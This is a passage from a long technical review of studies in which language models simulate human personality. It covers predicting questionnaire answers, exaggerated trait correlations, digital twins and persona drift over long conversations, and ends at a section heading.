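*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used data from 816 Chinese participants, collected online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant had completed a 20-item Big Five inventory and nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion and resilience. The prompt listed a participant's 20 Big Five answers as facts about a character ("You are the life of the party: Disagree") and asked the model to rate the items of another questionnaire as that character. Seven models,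 including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did this for every participant without seeing how anyone had answered the other questionnaires. Five ran both with and without a reasoning mode, making 12 versions in all.

The main analysis compares correlations between scales, not each person's answers. It calculates how strongly each Big Five trait correlates with each of the other scales in the human data, then does the same with the model's answers. One set of correlations is plotted against the other, and a line is fitted. *R*² measures how closely the model's correlations follow the human pattern, and the slope measures how large they are relative to the human ones. A slope of 1 means that they are about as large as in people.

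For Gemini 2.5, *R*² was 0.92 and the slope was 1.42. The model nearly reproduced the pattern of correlations found in people but exaggerated their strength, so a correlation of 0.40 in people would typically be about 0.57 in its answers. All 12 versions had slopes above 1. Shuffling the Big Five items or asking one question at a time left Gemini's slope at 1.41 or 1.42.

Overlapping wording explains only part of the language models' results. Liu and colleagues built a baseline that weighted each Big Five answer by how similar its question's wording was to that of the item being predicted. The baseline's slope was 0.99, but its *R*² was only 0.52.

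Individual predictions were much weaker. For the five models with published figures, the correlation between predicted and real scores across people averaged 0.37 to 0.44. Even at 0.44, the typical error is only about 10% smaller than if the model had given everyone the average score, since √(1 − 0.44²) is 0.90. Such a small improvement is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that models can "precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits". But algorithms trained directly on the participants' data did only somewhat better, so the 20 answers probably don't contain much more useful information.

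### Right correlations, wrong people

A model can pass the group test and fail the individual one, or the reverse. In this invented example, two models predict four people's anxiety from their neuroticism scores.

| Person | Neuroticism (1 to 5) | Real anxiety (1 to 7) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Cai | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Dev | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
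| Correlation with neuroticism | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with real anxiety | | | −0.29 | 0.60 |

Model A exactly reproduces the human correlation between neuroticism and anxiety, but it misses each person's anxiety score by three points. Model B misses by only 1.5 points each time, and no linear prediction from neuroticism could do better. But its anxiety scores correlate perfectly with neuroticism because they depend on nothing else, while real anxiety also depends on people's jobs, their health and the kind of week they are having.

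The same thing happens with several traits. Let *y* be the real score, ŷ the best linear prediction of it from a set of traits, and *R* the correlation between the two. The prediction error is uncorrelated with each trait *x*, so *x* has the same covariance with ŷ as with *y*. But ŷ varies less than *y*, with a standard deviation only *R* times as large. It follows that

corr(*x*, ŷ) = corr(*x*, *y*)/*R*.

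If the traits predict anxiety with an *R* of 0.7, every correlation comes out 1.43 times as large as it should be. The less accurately the description predicts the outcome, the greater the exaggeration.

So a model can exaggerate correlations without representing people in a strange way. An ordinary linear regression in Liu and colleagues' study also exaggerated them, and its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as they added random noise to its predictions. Random variation in a model's answers shrinks the slope and the individual correlation by the same factor. This also explains why the models with the steepest slopes predicted individuals best, which Liu and colleagues regard as a sign of a core mechanism. In the five models with published figures, the slope was always between 3.6 and 3.8 times the individual correlation, as expected if the models differed mainly in how noisy their answers were.

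Liu and colleagues' alternative explanation is that the model acts as an idealised participant, without the careless clicks and passing moods that weaken correlations in human data. The models' answers were more internally consistent, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for people. When the researchers corrected the human correlations for unreliability, the slopes fell to around 1. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.75, a slope of 1.42 becomes 1.07.

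The numbers fit, but a prediction from Big Five answers leaves out both measurement error and everything real about a person that the Big Five don't determine, and the correction can't separate the two. Carelessness seems to be a small part of what is left out, since correlations among the 309 participants who hadn't rushed were only 1.08 times as large as in the full sample.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they reach their answers. Liu and colleagues used other models to identify which of the 20 items each prediction relied on, then compared these with the items that mattered in a regression on the human data. The two sets of weights correlated at only 0.21 across individual items, but at 0.98 when the items were pooled into the five traits. The models therefore picked the right trait but were poor at identifying which of its items were the most informative. The 0.98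 is less impressive than it looks because, with only five traits to weigh, the word-similarity baseline reached 0.79.

The reasoning often included a short character sketch, describing someone as sensitive and prone to worry, for example. Models that received only the sketch predicted individuals almost as well (correlations of 0.35 to 0.40) as models that received the 20 answers. Giving a model both the sketch and the answers raised the correlation by 0.003 to 0.026, probably because the sketch saves the model some of the work of interpreting the scores. The paper attributes this gain to new information that emerges in the sketch, but a sketch written from the scores can't contain new facts about the person.

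### Rotating the questionnaires

The Big Five are broad by design, so a model might predict a person's other answers less well if it knew only how lonely they were. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) used data from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires, on empathy, positive and negative feelings, peace of mind, the Big Five, sense of self, life satisfaction and loneliness. For each questionnaire in turn, the model took a student's ratings as its persona and answered the other six.

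The 14 models were small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and half were base models. Among the instruction-tuned models for which the paper gives details, Qwen 14B matched the human pattern best. Its correlations between subscales agreed with the students' at 0.81. This table shows the slopes for nine models. The last column is for a regression on the models' activations.

| Model | Type | Slope of the answers | Slope from activations |
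|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | tuned | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| Llama 1B | tuned | 0.53 | 1.44 |
| Qwen 3B | tuned | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3B | tuned | 0.85 | 1.63 |
| Llama 8B | base | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Qwen 14B | base | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B | tuned | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 7B | tuned | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 14B | tuned | 1.53 | 1.77 |

The smallest models understated the human correlations and the largest exaggerated them, so a slope of exactly 1 isn't a sign of success. The base version of Llama 8B may have reached 1 because its noise cancelled out the exaggeration. Most models also added a small positive correlation, typically about 0.10, between subscales that are unrelated in people. A tendency to agree with everything could cause this, but Hsu and colleagues didn't test it.

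They disagree with Liu and colleagues about measurement error. After correcting the human correlations between the seven questionnaires, they still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. But when they used all 16 subscales, the corrected slopes were 0.62 to 0.92, which would mean the models understate the correlations. Several of these subscales have only two items, and one has an alpha of 0.30. For a pair of subscales with alphas of 0.30 and 0.60, the correction multiplies the human correlation by 2.4, so almost any model would appear to understate it. Keeping only the subscales with alphas of at least 0.80 raised the slopes to between 1.22 and 1.36, but left only ten correlations.

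Hsu and colleagues are probably right to distrust corrections based on two-item scales. The answer does depend on which scales are used, but that choice matters less than the dispute suggests, because a good prediction from one short questionnaire should exaggerate more than measurement error alone would explain.

#### Looking inside the models

The researchers also looked for the human pattern in the models' activations. They adapted the persona-vector method to find a direction for each subscale by contrasting prompts containing the highest possible answers on that subscale with prompts containing the lowest. If these traits are related in a model as they are in people, the directions for loneliness and life satisfaction should be roughly opposite.

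The similarities between directions correlated with the human correlations at 0.66 in the tuned Qwen 14B, 0.42 in the tuned Qwen 7B and 0.37 in the tuned Llama 8B, but at most 0.14 in any base model. Similar wording in the questionnaires explained almost none of this. Yet the base version of Qwen 14B, where the correlation was 0.13, still gave answers with a slope of 1.28. Evidently, either a model can link traits in its answers without arranging its directions this way, or the method doesn't detect how it arranges them.

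The last column of the table comes from a probe, a simple regression that predicts a student's real answer from the model's activations just before it responds. The probe's slopes are high even for the smallest models. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these models hold information about the student that their answers don't reflect.

A less interesting explanation is that the probe itself learned how loneliness relates to life satisfaction, since the researchers trained it on the students' real answers. The activations would then only need to contain a record of the questionnaire in the prompt, which even a tiny model's should. The probe's slopes would be similar for every model and above 1, for the same reason that the plain regression's slope was above 1. In tests on artificial data, the probing method inflated slopes, to about 1.5 when the data were noisy. When the researchers pushed Llama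 8B's activations along the fitted directions, the effects on its answers correlated with the human pattern at 0.28 in one experiment, but the correlation of 0.14 in another was not significant. So there is no good evidence yet that the models use these directions when they play a student.

### Two hours of interview

If poor information causes both the weak predictions and the exaggeration, a much richer description should reduce both problems. Park, Zou and colleagues collected the richest descriptions so far in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (first posted in 2024). They have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and the results below come from those later simulations.

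An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, first asking for their life story. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a 44-item Big Five inventory, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

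The model played each participant from five descriptions. The least detailed gave only political ideology, party, race, gender and age. Another was a paragraph the participant had written about themselves. The other three were the participant's survey answers, the interview transcript, and both together. To keep the model from copying answers, Park and colleagues withheld the survey question being predicted, and for the Big Five they withheld every item on the trait being predicted. They also dropped 27 survey questions that closely matched something in the interview.

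| Description | GSS accuracy | Big Five correlation | Big Five error (1 to 5) | Games error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Own paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| *Same guess for everyone* | 59.3% | | 0.65 | 0.28 |
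| *The person two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

People repeated only 79.5% of their own survey answers, so a model can't reasonably be expected to reach 100%. Park and colleagues planned from the start to report normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. They calculate it for each person, but dividing the averages gives approximate values of 0.92 for interview and survey together, 0.87 for the interview and 0.76 for demographics.

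The 0.76 is only slightly higher than the 0.75 that the same formula gives for picking the most common answer to every question, without knowing anything about the person. A more informative scale would put this guess at 0% and the person's own consistency at 100%. On that scale, predictions from demographics score about 5%, from the interview 50%, and from the interview and survey together 67%.

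The Big Five correlations also need care, because Park and colleagues calculate them within each person, across the five traits, and then average over people. Most people rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a model that predicts this pattern for everyone will get a decent correlation for almost anyone. That is probably why predictions from demographics reach a correlation of 0.73 even though their average error, 0.65 of a point, is no lower than if everyone were given the average profile. The richer descriptions reduce the error, but a normalised correlation of 0.91 (0.86/0.95) would hide how much remains.

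In the games, no description did noticeably better than predicting the average choice. The richer descriptions gave lower correlations (0.45 to 0.50) than the two thin ones (0.56 and 0.57). Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the model choosing more rationally than people do.

#### What the interview adds

The participants' own paragraphs predicted their answers no better than demographics did, which is discouraging for anyone who writes personas by hand. The full two-hour interview wasn't necessary either, since removing a random 80% of it lowered survey accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when the transcript was turned into bullet points, which removes the person's manner of speaking, so the facts evidently matter more than that manner.

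Some of this is retrieval rather than inference. The interviews state the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and give a basis for working out about four in ten. For example, a model can work out that a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work, which takes good reading comprehension but no theory of personality. The Big Five results are better evidence about unassigned traits, although a two-hour life story no doubt includes many remarks about being shy or disorganised.

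Simulations given only demographic information answered more like the model's default persona than like the people they represented. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared each simulation with one that received no information about the person. The demographic simulations agreed with this default persona on 75% of answers and with the real participants on 61%. Simulations given both interview and survey data agreed with the participants on 73% of answers and with the default persona on 64%.

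Richer descriptions also reduced the exaggeration, as the formula predicts. The average correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.12 in people, compared with 0.36 when the model was given demographics and 0.21 when it was given interview and survey answers. Correlations between attitudes and political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 in people. The model's answers had 70% of the human spread with demographics and 87% with the fuller description. A researcher who used the demographic personas to study polarisation would greatly overestimate how closely Americans' attitudes align with each other and with their ideology.

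Training can improve on this, though mainly when the descriptions are good. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' answers to the same questions. The model reached 75.2% when given interviews and surveys but only 62.2% when given demographics. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, reached 72.6% from demographics and survey answers. That equals Claude's best result, but unlike Claude, the trees required other participants' answers to every question they predicted.

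### Digital twins

Researchers often call a persona built from one real person's data a digital twin. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) examined how closely these twins match the people they are based on. One experiment used data from 2,058 Americans who had answered questions in four rounds. Several models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, received a text summary of each person's earlier answers and predicted that person's responses to 17 tasks, mostly classic tests of biased judgement.

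Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, depending on the model. But when Zhang and Ma correlated predictions with real answers across people, one item at a time, most correlations were below 0.30. For about half the tasks, these correlations were no better than chance. When they correlated predictions with answers within each person, across the items of a task, the correlations were medium to large.

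Accuracy and within-person correlations can both be high because people resemble one another. If nearly everyone rates one item high and another low, a twin that does the same will match almost any profile. Only the comparison across people shows whether the model can distinguish between them, which is usually why each person has a separate twin.

The twins' predictions also leaned towards the middle, too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. In a later experiment on the Big Five, Zhang and Ma used real answers from part of the sample to correct each item's average. This fixed the average scores but hardly changed the item-by-item correlations, because adding the same amount to everyone's prediction can't change who scores higher than whom.

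The relevance of the information mattered more than the amount. Twins given only the answers most closely related to the Big Five did nearly as well as twins given everything available, while those given only demographics did poorly. Even the best-informed twins failed a strict test of measurement invariance on one inventory and passed it only partly on another, so their scores can't safely be compared with people's.

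Zhang and Ma point out that, in any persona prompt, changing only a character's age to 65 may also lead the model to answer as if the character's health, income and employment had changed. An experiment meant to isolate age then measures the combined effect of all these changes. This should be less of a problem for a twin with a detailed history, because the prompt already specifies more of those details.

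The models are also weak at answering as people would have at a particular time. The researchers had survey data from successive stages of the pandemic and varied the date and the news in the prompt. The models usually recognised the date, but their accuracy barely changed. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, it stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. People's answers in 2020 depended on what they feared and didn't yet know, which may be hard to simulate with a model trained on text about how the pandemic turned out.

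The twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 bias effects found in the human sample. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the refusal rate was below 10% for all five models with reported figures. One reason for these gaps is that a twin often has access to the right answer, so it can't be misled the way the person it copies can. When asked how many African countries there are after being given a misleading number meant to sway their guess, three of the models correctly answered 54 in at least 93% of cases.

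### Numbers in place of words

Describing personality in words may be part of the problem. A phrase such as "very high extraversion" has many associations, and the model has to infer how a person like that would use a five-point scale. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, instead propose training a model to take a personality directly as five numbers, one for each Big Five trait.

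Milano and Marocco started with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, and left their original weights unchanged. They added a small network that converts a person's five trait scores into eight artificial "words" placed before each question, along with other small parts that adjust the model's later layers. For Qwen, these additions have about 5.9 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model's size. They trained the additions on 15,775 people's answers to 30 items of a 50-item inventory, with each person's trait scores as input.

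To create a synthetic respondent, they draw five numbers at random from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as the human scores. The model then assigns a probability to each answer from 1 to 5, and the software picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. If the software always took the most likely answer, two respondents with the same five numbers would give identical answers, and the correlations would be too tidy for the same reason as Model B's.

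Their main measure comes from factor analysis, which estimates how strongly each item reflects each underlying trait. That strength is the item's loading, λ. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings in human data (*H*) with those in synthetic data (*S*):

φ = Σ λ*_H_* λ*_S_* / √(Σ λ*_H_*² · Σ λ*_S_*²).

The congruence coefficient is 1 if the loadings are proportional. By convention, 0.85 is a fair match and 0.95 or more means the factors are effectively the same. The results below are for Qwen, on the 20 items it wasn't trained on and on the BFI-2, a separate inventory.

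| Respondents | 20 new items | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Persona in words ("very high") | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Persona as a list of scores in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Trained with five numbers | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Same training, no language model | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The trained version did far better than the prompts and came close to a fair match. Its weakest trait was neuroticism, at 0.74 on both sets of items over five training runs. For the fifth row, Milano and Marocco replaced the language model with a small network that received only a numerical summary of each item's text. The structure mostly disappeared, so it depended on the language model's knowledge of what the items mean.

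The comparison doesn't show that numbers are better than words, because the trained version had learned from thousands of people's answers and the prompted versions had no such training. A list of scores in the prompt did only slightly better than verbal labels, which suggests that training made most of the difference. A fairer test would train the same model on personas described in words. Qwen2.5-1.5B is also very small, and a current commercial model would probably get more out of a prompt.

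Milano and Marocco next gave the synthetic respondents questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, none of which were used in training. For each questionnaire, they compared its correlations with the Big Five traits to those published for humans, and the two profiles matched at 0.87 on average. They also tested a crude rule that used no model and assumed that the four desirable traits go with good outcomes and neuroticism with bad ones. It did nearly as well, at 0.82.

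A stricter analysis put all five traits into one regression, which removes most of the effect of this general niceness. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit in all ten trained models, and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership, as in people. The expected trait was the strongest predictor of procrastination in only six of the ten models, and of self-esteem in only five.

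Grit could also be compared directly, because 4,029 people had taken both questionnaires. Its correlation with conscientiousness was 0.56 in people and 0.54 in the synthetic sample, while its correlation with openness was 0.08 and 0.37. The model reproduced the main link but exaggerated the link with openness, much as prompting for one good trait tends to bring in the others.

None of this tests how accurately the model predicts individuals, because the synthetic respondents aren't copies of real people. The method could in principle produce a population like Model A's, with convincing correlations but no resemblance to any particular person. Milano and Marocco could run a better test with the 3,944 real participants they kept out of the training. They could give the model each participant's trait scores, estimated from some of the items, and check its predictions on the rest.

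## Whether traits last through writing and conversation

In most of the experiments so far, the model answered soon after reading its persona prompt. A chatbot character or a simulated student has to keep its persona through a long exchange, as the prompt falls further back in the text. Gradual loss of the persona over a conversation is called persona drift. In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) ran a small early test in which agents took a personality questionnaire before and after writing a story.

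### A questionnaire before and after a story

Frisch and Giulianelli used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and gave it one of two prompts. One described a "creative" character who was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. The other described an "analytical" character who was the opposite on all five traits. They sampled many responses to each prompt and treated each response as a separate agent.

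Every agent answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory, wrote a personal story of about 800 words without naming its traits, and answered the inventory again. In a second version, the writing prompt also contained a story by an agent from the other group. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, calculated from the published totals.

| Trait | Creative, before | Analytical, before | Analytical, after writing alone | Analytical, after reading a creative story and writing |
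|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Agreeableness | 4.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Neuroticism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Openness | 4.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Before the agents wrote anything, the groups differed widely on every trait except neuroticism. The creative agents scored only 2.0 on it, even though their prompt described them as neurotic.

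Writing a single story then raised the analytical agents' scores on all five traits. Conscientiousness rose the most, by about 1.6 points, which took agents meant to be unconscientious past the midpoint of the scale. The creative agents' scores hardly changed in either version.

The analytical agents started near the bottom of every scale, so vaguer or more neutral answers would also have raised all five scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because conscientiousness rose past the midpoint and extraversion barely changed.

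Frisch and Giulianelli counted each story's words in 62 categories, such as pronouns and positive emotion, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups of agents apart by these counts. The classifier was right 98.5% of the time when agents wrote alone, but only 66% when they had read a story from the other group.

The groups seem to have partly swapped vocabularies rather than just converging. When agents wrote alone, those with higher extraversion scores used more positive-emotion words (a correlation of 0.70) and fewer angry words (−0.66). After they read the other group's stories, both correlations changed sign, to −0.23 and 0.27. The creative agents also used more words for sadness and negative emotion than before, but still described themselves on the questionnaire exactly as they had at the start.

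### Why a persona might fade

One possible cause of fading traits is that the persona prompt becomes a smaller share of the text. A model computes each new word from everything before it, using a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier words. If it weighted them all equally, a persona prompt of *p* words followed by *n* other words would get *p*/(*p* + *n*) of the weight. The creative prompt has 14 words, so after an 800-word story its share would be under 2%. Real models don't weight words equally, but the amount of other text they must weight still grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reviews this explanation, called attention decay, among others.

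A second possibility is imitation. Continuing a text well usually means matching its style, so an agent may pick up its partner's tone. A third is that the agent returns to its default persona, which training has made agreeable and orderly. This can combine with the first possibility, with the agent returning to its default as the prompt's influence weakens.

Frisch and Giulianelli's design can separate imitation from the other two, because an agent writing alone has no partner to copy. Imitation therefore can't have caused the rise in the analytical agents' scores when they wrote alone. If it had affected the questionnaire answers, reading a creative agent's story should have raised the scores further, but most rose less. Imitation does look like the best explanation for the swap in vocabulary.

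The design can't show whether traits changed because other text made up a growing share of the context or because the agents returned to the model's default. The combined version roughly doubled the amount of other text and mostly produced smaller changes, which counts against a simple effect of length. The creative agents' stability fits a return to the default if they were already close to it, but the experiment had no agents without a persona to show where the default was. Filler text of different lengths would also have helped separate the two explanations.

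A model's default character may also shift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three open models' activations through long conversations and found that they often moved away from the ordinary assistant character when the topic was therapy or philosophy, but generally not when it was coding.

### Agents in debate

*Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested traits in conversation rather than in a single story. Pairs of agents debated 100 topics, such as whether governments should provide free public transport. Each agent had a high or low level of every Big Five trait and had to reply in under 50 words without mentioning its traits. GPT-4o debated GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek 67B. Five models then judged the speakers' traits, but the accuracy results exclude DeepSeek because it gave too many invalid answers.

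Three judges correctly identified over 90% of the speakers with high agreeableness, openness or conscientiousness, but did clearly worse on speakers with low levels. A judge that called everybody agreeable would identify every highly agreeable speaker and miss every disagreeable one, so the 90% alone is weak evidence that the judges can detect these traits. The judges often missed high extraversion and high neuroticism. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other was only 0.10 to 0.29 for extraversion, compared with 0.24 to 0.69 for agreeableness.

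A separate analysis based on word counts suggested that an agent's conversation partner affected how well its language matched its assigned traits. GPT-4o's language matched its assigned agreeableness 68% and 65% of the time with the other two partners, but only 52% of the time with DeepSeek, which is close to chance. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the agent may have adjusted its personality to its partner, as people do. DeepSeek also followed instructions poorly and wrote replies of erratic length, so GPT-4o may have had less sensible arguments to answer. No model's language matched its assigned openness more than 51% of the time.

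Despite its title, the study doesn't measure whether a persona lasts. The judges gave each speaker one verdict per debate, so a trait that faded halfway through would look the same as one that was weak throughout.

### A hundred rounds later

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, directly measured change over time. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the spaceship computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of just over 100 rounds. The user's lines were fixed in advance. One kind of dialogue used interview questions about the character's life, and the other used ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a trip to Lyon.

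The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions at each, including the Big Five interview from *InCharacter*. As the dialogues went on, the characters' scores moved away from their known personalities and towards those of the same model with no persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the plain model's fell by 41% between the first test and the last. The characters also became more likely to refuse harmful requests, as the plain model does.

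Frisch and Giulianelli lacked this comparison, which supports the explanation that models return to their default behavior. Because the user's lines were fixed, the model also had no partner whose personality it could copy. Length alone can't explain the results, because the persona faded faster with ordinary requests than with interview questions, even in dialogues with the same amount of text. The characters' replies were significantly less faithful from about the seventh round with ordinary requests, but only near the end with interview questions. The persona faded in every model, though less in larger ones.

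Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on an unusual persona for a chatbot, someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models talk with a neutral listener for 18 turns. At three points, the model playing the persona filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three of the seven models, acting as judges, rated the conversation so far on the observer's version. Both scales run from 0 to 36.

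| Persona | Measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ADHD | self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong ADHD | observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate ADHD | observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The agents kept describing themselves the same way while showing fewer and fewer symptoms, so the questionnaire is a poor way to check for drift, at least in conversations of this length. For the strong persona, observer ratings fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The real decline was probably steeper than the table shows, because each rating covered everything said up to that point. If the ratings are roughly averages, the last six turns alone would have scored about 11.

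The ratings may have fallen because the conversation changed topic. A student talking about weekend plans has less occasion to mention losing a homework worksheet. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested this by comparing free conversation with a script that kept returning to lectures, group work and homework. Over nine exchanges, observer ratings of the strong persona fell by 4.0 points in free conversation and by 0.1 with the script. So the models could still produce the behaviour when the subject came up. But the scripted questions may also have acted as reminders of the persona, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of giving the models more chances to show the behaviour.

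### Reminders and retraining

Leins and colleagues tried several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Without a reminder, these current models still drifted, with average observer ratings of ADHD symptoms falling from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54.

The simplest reminder, an instruction to remember the persona, slowed the decline by 22% to 27%. Repeating the whole persona description slowed it by 35% to 38%. Reminding the agent only after a monitor had detected drift worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule. In the best method, another model compared the agent's recent behaviour with the start of the conversation and wrote a few sentences about what to correct. This slowed the decline by 87%.

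The 87% figure covers only the period after the second of seven measurements, when the reminders could begin to have an effect. Over the whole conversation, the average score under this method still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, about 60% less than the drop without reminders. The model writing the corrections also saw the agent's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success, so its corrections were aimed at the test itself. The researchers didn't check whether other parts of the persona held up as well.

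Retraining the model is more work but needs no reminders during the conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a therapy patient, a student and a chat partner. They were responding to failures such as a depressed patient who becomes cheerful after a single reply. In reinforcement learning, a model produces text, receives a score and adjusts its weights to score higher next time. Here the score came from a judge model, which marked each line *r_t* as consistent (1) or inconsistent (0) with the persona prompt *P*. For a conversation of *T* lines, consistency is

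*C* = (1/*T*) Σ *J*(*P*, *r_t*),

where *J* is the judge's mark. A second measure compares each line with all the earlier ones and gives it 0 if it contradicts any of them. A third asks questions about the character's beliefs and checks whether the answers implied by the conversation still match the prompt.

Training on these measures reduced inconsistency by over 55%. Abdulhai and colleagues had checked the measures against human judgments, but they evaluated the trained models with the same kind of automatic score they had used as a reward. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models learning to score well. The formula also makes no allowance for legitimate change, so it may penalize a patient who feels better after a good session or a depressed person who laughs at a joke.

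### When variation is part of the trait

Whether such moments are mistakes depends on what a trait is. In Whole Trait Theory, a trait is a distribution of momentary states, so an extravert will be quiet fairly often, though less often than an introvert. Goals, beliefs and moods help determine when. On this view, a role-playing agent that acts differently in different situations could be behaving like a person.

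Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, applied the theory to language-model agents. They set one Big Five trait high or low and used the same prompts in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone upset. The partner was always an agent without a persona. According to a judge model, the differences between high and low personas were clearest in small talk and the artwork task, and weaker in the dispute and the comforting conversation.

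The agents' decisions also varied with their traits. Extraverts reached agreement more often than introverts about the artworks (80% compared with 40%) but less often in the dispute (10% compared with 20%). Anxious agents agreed with their partner in 90% of the artwork conversations and in none of the disputes. Highly agreeable agents gave up more than 40% of the refund by the end, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10%.

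Han and colleagues favour adaptation over inconsistency as the explanation, because the changes fitted each setting's goals and mood. But the evidence is weak. The agreement rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten conversations per condition, so the difference between 10% and 20% would be a single conversation. Almost any pattern could also be explained as adaptation after the fact, including one where anxious agents were stubborn about the artworks and yielding over the refund.

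Scores for positive-emotion words barely changed across the four settings. Highly agreeable agents scored between 10.3 and 10.4, and disagreeable ones between 4.6 and 4.7. A person would surely sound less cheerful in a quarrel over a refund than in small talk, but there was no human comparison to show how much change to expect.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that models' questionnaire scores varied more on retesting than people's did, and they propose that a model's traits depend on its input and lack the long-term stability of human personality. That stability is as essential to Whole Trait Theory as the variation is, since people's weekly averages hardly change.

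A simple model shows what would separate adaptation from drift. Let *d* be the default persona's score on a trait, *m* the score that a persona prompt produces at the start, and *b* the effect of the current situation. Later in the conversation the score is

*x* = *d* + *w*(*m* − *d*) + *b*,

where *w* is the share of the persona's effect that remains. With pure adaptation, *w* stays at 1 and only *b* changes. With drift, *w* falls towards 0. If two opposite personas are in the same situation and it affects both equally, *b* cancels out and the gap between them is *w*(*m*₁ − *m*₂). The shrinking of the gap therefore gives an estimate of *w*. In Frisch and Giulianelli's experiment, after agents had written alone, *w* was about 0.9 for extraversion, 0.56 for openness and 0.26 for conscientiousness.

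Even a shrinking gap isn't conclusive evidence of drift, because some situations make everyone behave alike. A bold Nora Pell and a timid one should both be quiet at a funeral. A better test is to have both chat with passengers, attend a funeral and then chat with passengers again. If they were only adapting to the funeral, the original gap should return in full without a reminder. If they were drifting, the gap should stay smaller, with both Noras closer to the model's default, and keep shrinking as the conversation goes on.

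The hundred-round dialogues come closest to this test, since the characters faced the same interview questions repeatedly. Their answers kept moving towards the default and didn't recover. This is hard to call adaptation, because a person who spends the afternoon giving out recipes can still answer interview questions much as they did that morning. The ADHD results are more mixed, because the scripted conversations suggest that at least part of the decline over nine exchanges came from the change of subject.

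## From questionnaire answers to decisions

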